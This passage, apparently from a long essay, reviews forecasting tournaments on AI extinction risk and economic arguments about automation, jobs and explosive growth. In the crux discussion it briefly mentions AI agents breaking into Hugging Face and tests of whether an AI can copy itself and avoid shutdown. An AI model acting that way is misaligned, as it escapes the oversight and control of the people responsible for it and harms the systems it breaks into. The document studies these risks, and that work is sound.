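No one can tell whether the true figure is higher than forecasters think, either. A reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and is hard to reconcile with their confident statement that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had said they would examine only reasons for overestimation, because people who want governments to restrict AI must justify their numbers. That reason concerns who has to prove their case and is not evidence that the risk is low.

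The thought experiment also applies to underestimates. Suppose a third forecaster knows everything F knows but rounds every chance below 1% down to zero. Under the Brier score, this forecaster loses exactly as much on average as G does by rounding up, and is just as hard to detect. The logarithmic score would reveal the error the first time one of the "impossible" events happened, but that would take about 20,000 questions on average. A sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at effectively zero therefore can't rely on an ordinary track record any more than someone who puts it at 10%.

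## What happened when specialists and skilled forecasters debated the risk?

Even if no track record can show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, people who disagree can still try to persuade each other. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, paid 169 people to do this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics.

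### Four months of argument

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the combined groups debated the questions and forecast again. Many of the 59 questions would not be resolved for decades.

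The organisers could not pay anyone for being right about 2100. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander's essay about the results on his blog Astral Codex Ten, they rewarded participants for accurately forecasting nearer events and for making arguments that persuaded others. For distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's answers.

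The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of the world's people died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The AI figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's post on AI risk and include only specialists in AI. The other figures come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

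| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

These figures leave out a permanent loss of control in which most people survive, so they are not estimates of every end-of-civilisation scenario.

Several teams argued that even a hostile AI would struggle to find and kill everyone in remote places, and would gain little by trying. This argument seems to explain little of the disagreement between the groups. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the specialists. The groups differed much more about the catastrophe itself, which the specialists thought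 nearly six times as likely.

The specialists still thought extinction more likely when both groups assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, so they disagreed about more than how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, that assumption raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and that of about twenty AI specialists from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered.

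The two groups agreed more closely on what to do. When the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Why hardly anyone moved

Neither side persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no result will embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

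The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias. Someone who thinks the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. Overestimating other people's concern is an error, but it is about the other participants rather than AI. The explanation also applies to the superforecasters, who faced no greater consequences for a wrong answer about 2100 and were just as hard to persuade.

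Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers had asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters he dealt with suspected that recent progress was hype. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, another participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects. A third recalled spending about 90 minutes on one early forecast, then waiting so long for replies that they no longer remembered the details clearly.

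The specialists were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned about the risks of AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, while a fifth of the superforecasters did. Different specialists might have given a lower median estimate.

Choosing different forecasters could have changed the forecasters' median too. Alexander points out that in the summer of 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a similar global catastrophe at 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' 9%.

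The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This would favour the superforecasters if people who predict opinions well also predict events well. But the superforecasters' advantage in predicting answers came entirely from predicting those of other superforecasters. They were no better than the specialists at predicting specialists' answers, so they may just have known their own community well.

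### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, counting different versions of a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

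| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists had given each of the four results a higher probability than the skilled forecasters had. Multiplied together, the four ratios between the groups' probabilities favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, but this treats each group as a single forecaster and the results as unrelated. The results are closely related, because the same advance in language models lay behind all of them, and anyone who underestimated that advance was bound to be wrong four times. The evidence is probably closer in strength to a single result, which favours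 the specialists by between two and four to one.

Specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The specialists' better record on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly.

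Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

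Individual forecasters still failed to beat predictions that assumed no change or extended the current trend, neither of which requires knowledge of the subject. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so skill could add little. Similarly, Tetlock's nuclear forecasters clearly beat a prediction of "no change" after ten years but not after five.

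Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat extrapolating the trend. Extrapolation is hard to beat while nothing interrupts the trend, but it would not help predict an event that has never happened.

### Do the better forecasters worry less?

Scores on near-term questions have not so far shown whose views of the distant future to trust, although the tournament's designers hoped they would. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

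This undermines a common reason for siding with the superforecasters. After the tournament's results came out in 2023, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25%, partly because people with excellent forecasting records thought it much less likely. On the questions that have resolved, those people have been no more accurate than the specialists, and less accurate about AI. Their low estimates may still be right, but their general record is no longer much of a reason to prefer those estimates.

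A correlation near zero does not prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run questions. Even if all 169 participants were in the comparison, chance alone would often produce a correlation anywhere between −0.15 and 0.15. Luck in the accuracy scores also weakens the measured correlation, and 38 questions, several of them about the same trends, cannot separate skilled people from lucky ones very well. If half of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear on average as 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.14, which a sample this size could easily miss.

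The result doesn't make the two estimates equally credible either. If the true risk is near 3%, a forecast of 0.38% is badly wrong, however well the forecasters predicted hydrogen prices. Most of the resolved questions have little to do with how AI might kill people. Even the AI questions were about what systems could do, and participants disagreed strongly about the danger even when they assumed that AGI existed.

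A second set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by that year that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. Others cover employment and the share of the American economy from software. These questions will test the forecasts over eight years instead of three, but that period still ends long before 2100.

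### Looking for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and only one subject, AI. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended them. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

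The sceptics and the worried participants read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the dispute. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

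In this debate, "existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. No one will ever score the collapse part of this definition, because that would mean waiting a million years.

The main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

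Some individuals' estimates would change more than the average suggests. The institute gives an example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. Such a question would matter a great deal to that person, but it counts as only 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of the people in each group found a question at least this informative.

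The gap is also hard to close for a mathematical reason. People with consistent beliefs expect their future estimate to equal their present one on average, since otherwise they would change it now. If both sides agree on how likely each answer to a question is, and the worried side would remain more worried whatever the answer, the expected gap between them does not shrink. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about its likely answer. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

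The participants did not find the near-term economic effects of AI to be strong cruxes, so a surprising figure for jobs or growth before 2030 might not change either side's view much. The worried group cared more about whether researchers would learn to give AI systems the right goals. Sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and lethal technology, because they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is the kind of event the sceptics had asked for, although it did not show that an AI can survive attempts to shut it down.

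Over longer periods, the two sides' forecasts were close. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

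The sceptics based their forecasts on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group on the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. No event before 2030 was likely to show which was the better reference class. Several sceptics still found their own estimates alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### What forecasters have changed their minds about since

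The institute now surveys a much larger group every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 with more than 300 specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* lists leading computer scientists and economists, staff of AI companies, and policy researchers among the specialists, which makes them a broader group than the specialists of 2022.

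One of its first forecasts soon looked too cautious, making this the second exercise in which specialists had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Only 23% of the specialists expected AI to master FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated.

Panel members had already begun to revise their views by spring 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI would be by 2040. The question used Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*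 compares the answers of people who took part both times.

| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Specialists | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters raised their estimate about twice as much as the specialists did, which halved the gap between the groups. On some questions they now expect faster progress than the specialists do. Their median date for an AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for specialists. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The superforecasters' median arrival date, assuming it does arrive by then, was 2047, and the specialists' was 2050.

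The survey's forecasters expected the longest task that an AI could complete 80% of the time to increase from one and a half hours in April to about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a result of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

People who expect AI to be more important do not necessarily think it is more dangerous. Almost 70% of the superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the specialists. The sceptics in the 2023 study had also expected powerful AI, but did not expect it to end civilisation this century.

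The panel forecast the risks from AI between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. As in 2022, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 12% without assuming rapid progress. AI has since advanced much faster than they expected, so the new panel's lower figures probably reflect its different membership more than any reassuring news.

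The panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. Specialists put it at 62% and superforecasters at 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. This forecast will be much easier to score than one about extinction, but a deadly accident with an AI-controlled power grid would be weak evidence about whether people could permanently lose control of AI.

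Combining the figures of 2% and 10% into one overall estimate requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. In the panel's first survey, the institute instead asked what percentage of panel members would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched what had happened. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average answer among specialists was 23%, which the institute originally reported as the chance they gave the scenario of happening by 2030. Readers, including titotal, pointed out the mistake.

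The difference matters because people with different beliefs can give the same answer. Suppose one panellist sees a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it does not. That panellist would answer 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%. Another panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 34% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would also answer 34%. Some panellists may also have misread the question and given a probability, as at least one later said he had.

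Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the "slow" one included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less had to choose it as the nearest match. The institute replied that it had asked only for the best match and had told panellists that AI might advance faster in some areas than in others. It accepted the other criticism and corrected its report to say that the average specialist expected 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

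## How well have economic arguments about automation and growth predicted events?

The AI scenarios rely mainly on two economic arguments. One is that machines will take so much of the work that most people can no longer earn a living, which is the starting point of *The Intelligence Curse*. The other is that automated research will make the economy grow faster and faster, leaving institutions little time to adjust. Predictions of mass unemployment have a much longer record than predictions of explosive growth.

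### Four predictions about jobs

The economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous. Keynes thought such unemployment would be temporary, though people sometimes cite the essay as a failed prophecy of joblessness. He predicted that within a hundred years incomes in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that a fifteen-hour week would be enough to share out the remaining work. Even an eightfold rise needs growth of only 2.1% a year. Keynes was right about how much people would be able to produce, as output per person in Britain and the United States has already risen roughly four- to sixfold. But American employees still work about 34 hours a week on average, because people mostly chose to buy more instead of working less.

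"The Triple Revolution", a memorandum sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964, argued that computers and automatic machines could soon produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. It said that jobs would no longer be a workable way to distribute income, so the government should guarantee everyone an income as a right. A commission that Johnson appointed concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". American unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, helped by tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War.

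In 1983 the Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief expected the role of human labour to diminish in the same way as that of horses in farming, which tractors had first reduced and then eliminated. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. American employers, however, have added well over 60 million jobs since 1983.

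Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University produced the best-known modern estimate in *The Future of Employment* (2013). Working with machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, using how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one required. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations with more than a 70% chance of being automatable, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

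Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, not how many people would be out of work, though many readers missed the distinction. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD using the tasks individual workers reported. Because people in the same occupation often do different things, this estimate put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. Some of Frey and Osborne's individual estimates also look poor. They gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of automation, yet the United States had more of them ten years later. Software application developers got only 4%, and programming is now one of the first places economists look for the effects of AI.

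| Prediction | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930: incomes four to eight times as high | 2030 | Right |
| Keynes, 1930: a fifteen-hour week | 2030 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Triple Revolution, 1964: the economy would need ever fewer workers | None, but described as already under way | Wrong for at least sixty years |
| Leontief, 1983: human labour would go the way of the horse | None | Has not happened, but could still happen |
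| Frey and Osborne, 2013: computers could take over 47% of jobs | Perhaps 2023–33 | No loss of jobs on that scale, but they did not predict one |

Since the population has grown, the share of adults with jobs is a better test than the number of jobs. In the United States, that share was about 56% in 1964, 58% in 1983 and 59.3% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The share rose because women entered paid work. Among men aged 25 to 54, the share working or looking for work fell from about 97% in 1964 to about 89%. Machines may have contributed to that decline, but it took sixty years and was far smaller than the collapse the memorandum described.

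### Why new work appeared, and when it might not

The economist James Bessen has shown that machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth in the United States during the nineteenth century, so a weaver could make fifty times as much cloth in an hour. The number of weavers still grew, because cloth became so cheap that people bought more than fifty times as much of it. By the mid-twentieth century Americans had plenty of cloth, so further price cuts added little to sales and the jobs began to disappear. Automation therefore adds jobs in an industry only while sales grow faster than output per worker.

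When automation makes a product cheaper but people stop buying more of it, they spend the money they save on other things, which someone has to make. Many of the new jobs involve tasks that did not exist before. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The Triple Revolution memorandum anticipated the jobs that machines would take but not the new ones that people would invent.

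This protection depends on people being better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new tasks. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo as a race between automating old tasks and inventing new ones. People have won the race so far because each machine could do only a narrow range of things. If machines could learn new tasks as quickly as anyone invented them, people would lose. Nordhaus uses pilots to illustrate the difference between partial and full automation. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot leaves no human labour to make more productive.

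Even then, people might keep some work while computers remain scarce, because it can make sense to use computers where their advantage is greatest and leave the rest to humans. But this doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $2, employers have little reason to pay that person more than $2. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect people to lose this competition eventually. Some jobs would survive because customers want a human to do them, just as horses survived in racing and riding.

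Leontief's comparison of workers to horses is reasonable as a conditional forecast. Horses had no new tasks to move to because tractors and lorries could do almost everything that employers wanted from a horse. The failed predictions of mass unemployment are strong evidence that automating half of today's tasks does not cause it, but much weaker evidence about a machine that can do all of them, because no such machine has existed.

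### The missing jobs of 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. This fall is weaker evidence against mass unemployment than it appears. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the labour force had shrunk by a million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so about as many people had jobs as before. One economist Rainey quotes called the figures "awesomely strong" and thought employers were running out of people to hire. However, hourly wages had risen by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%, and wages usually rise faster than prices when employers have to compete for scarce workers.

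In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a new organisation called RAISE US compared current white-collar employment with the level it would have reached if its 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. The trend gave about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number was about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that this was mostly because employers had stopped hiring people, not because they had laid them off.

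More than half of the 1.5 million are jobs projected from the trend rather than jobs that people held in April 2023. If the workforce is growing more slowly, any projection from before the pandemic would be too high, although that would not explain why white-collar jobs fell while others grew. The researchers also point to higher interest rates, which discourage hiring, and to the many firms that took on too many office workers during the pandemic. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have replaced staff with it. Job advertisements provide more direct evidence. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, but in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

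RAISE US was set up to help workers through this kind of disruption, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is real. It started with more than $500 million, and its partners include Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

A better way to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates is to compare workers whose jobs AI can do with similar workers whose jobs it can't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, did this with payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated in occupations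 where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist workers.

The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the groups had begun to diverge before generative AI appeared. National surveys show a smaller effect than these payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their findings as an early description, not as proof that AI caused the gap.

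Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the effect in unemployment. They used a government survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year because so many of them enter the job market. The rate did not jump in the summer of 2026 relative to the previous four summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking made no significant difference.

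The two studies can both be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to the employment gap in exposed occupations but not to unemployment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The 2026 evidence points in that direction but falls far short of it. Economists would expect such evidence in the early stages of mass unemployment, but also if AI were displacing some office workers as looms displaced some weavers. A fall in the employment of experienced workers, with no new jobs elsewhere to absorb them, would be much harder to explain as ordinary automation.

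### How growth could explode

The date of one prediction of explosive growth has already passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. Growth had become faster as the population rose, so they used a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. They gave the date for this, partly in jest, as Friday 13 November 2026, when the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

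For a long time, more people had more ideas, and the resulting technology could feed more people. This loop stopped in the 1960s because richer families chose to have fewer children. Automated research could restart it, since companies can turn extra output into more computers without waiting for people to be born and educated.

Whether growth then accelerates depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. In a simple model that Nordhaus describes, output depends on technology *A*, and some of the output goes into research. With a constant number of workers, technology improves at a rate proportional to *A* raised to a power β:

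growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(β − 1)

Growth is steady if β is 1. It slows if β is less than 1, because each new idea takes more research than the last, and accelerates without limit if β is more than 1. If growth starts at 2% a year and β is 1.5, for example, it reaches 4% after 50 years, 8% after 75 and 20% after 90, and becomes infinite after 100.

Evidence from human research suggests that ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to maintain steady growth. Nordhaus adds that economists have not taken unbounded growth seriously because productivity growth has not accelerated. AI would have to expand research effort faster than ideas become harder to find, and nobody knows whether it can do this for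 long.

Nordhaus concentrates on another route to explosive growth, in which computers replace labour throughout the economy. If a taxi needs a driver, even free computing can make it only a little cheaper, because most of the fare pays for the driver's time. If a computer can drive, the whole service can become cheaper as computing does. Economists measure how easily computers can replace labour by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms increase their use of computers relative to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computers. If the elasticity is above 1, computers take a growing share of income, but if it is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck and further advances in computing eventually make little difference.

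The share of income matters because it determines how much each input contributes to growth:

growth of output = capital's share × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of labour

If effective capital (the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity) grows by 10% a year and labour does not grow, output grows by 4% when capital's share of income is 40% and by 8% when it is 80%. Faster growth also funds more investment in capital, so growth accelerates. In Nordhaus's simulation, where the productivity of capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, growth is too fast to fit on his graph after about 70 years.

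Wages in the simulation also grow by 200% a year by year 80, although workers receive a shrinking share of total income. In this type of model, with a fixed number of workers, the growth rate of wages equals the growth rate of output divided by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.25, wages grow four-fifths as fast as output, but with an elasticity of 10 they would grow only a tenth as fast. Explosive growth therefore impoverishes workers only if machines are close to perfect substitutes for them, so a scenario that predicts both explosive growth and falling wages needs a stronger assumption than one that predicts only growth.

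### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year and proposed ways to tell whether one was approaching. He first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products that were quickly becoming cheaper, which would raise overall growth. American spending on 89 types of goods and services since 1929 had shifted slightly away from such products, which lowered growth by about 0.1% a year. He then applied six tests to production.

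| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed up to about 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 1, too uncertain to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
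| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Overall ratio falling slowly | Negative |
| Rising share of information technology in capital | Rising, mainly software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate, this would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The final version of his paper was published in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared.

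Newer data have moved slightly closer to a singularity on two of the tests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth since the end of 2019 has averaged 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Nordhaus's measure also accounts for the amount of capital, so these figures are not directly comparable with his.

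The share of output that goes to workers has fallen to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The theory predicts this, but the share had been falling for years before generative AI, and Nordhaus warned that economists did not understand why. If it kept falling at his rate of 0.47 points a year, it would take about 70 years to reach 20%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation.

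However, extending a trend is a bad way to predict when explosive growth will begin. In the example with β at 1.5, growth rises from 2% to 4% in the first 50 years. Someone who expected it to keep rising at that average pace would predict 20% growth after another 400 years, but it arrives after 40. Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that explosive growth had not begun, and the data for 2026 support this. The tests and data can't show that it is a century away, because the method would give a distant date even if the theory were correct.

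### Does technology spread too slowly?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people and organisations to adopt them are separate stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Electric motors were available in the 1880s, but American factories gained little from them until the 1920s, because owners first had to replace buildings arranged around one central steam engine with layouts in which each machine had its own motor. Adoption is even slower in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can be fatal. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was assisting with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

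An early reader of Nordhaus's paper had made the same objection, that businesses take years or decades to learn how to use a new technology. Nordhaus replied that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas superintelligent machines would replace the intelligence behind it. Redesigning factories took so long partly because people had to work out how to do it. An AI system that could do a skilled employee's job could help businesses adopt it, and could use the software that offices already have.

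Growiec and Prettner add that competition would force firms to adopt AI, because firms that relied on slower human decisions would lose to rivals that used AI. But competition puts less pressure on hospitals, schools and governments, and electrification was slow despite it. Growiec and Prettner also expect that productivity may stagnate or fall for a time while companies reorganise.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a few AI companies could automate most of their own research even if other organisations, such as hospitals, were slow to adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment or 20% growth, but not a good reason to expect slow progress in AI itself. So far, productivity growth has been ordinary, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Most people who predict an explosion did not expect one by 2026 either, so the data are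 not yet evidence for either side.

### Models that assume the risk of extinction

Neither argument implies the end of civilisation on its own. An economy that no longer needed workers could still support them if governments shared the proceeds, and explosive growth could make everyone rich. Either outcome would lead to catastrophe only with a further cause, such as AI systems with dangerous goals or governments that stop caring about their citizens. In economic models that include extinction, economists assume its probability instead of deriving it.

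In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it. He asks how long they should use it before stopping with the wealth they have gained. His answer is until a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, where 10 is the ratio of growth to risk. A year of life starts out worth about six years' consumption and becomes more valuable as people grow richer.

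If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should use AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If extra wealth adds less to well-being than that, they might stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. The result also depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. In the logarithmic case, people should never start if that risk is 2%, but could continue for 940 years if it is 0.1%.

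Growiec and Prettner compare a wider range of outcomes, including extinction long after an AI takeover. They ask how much risk an ideal planner would accept for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to reduce that risk. In their model, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might give up the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. This changes only if well-being can increase without limit as people grow richer, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. They conclude that the world invests far too little in making AI safe.

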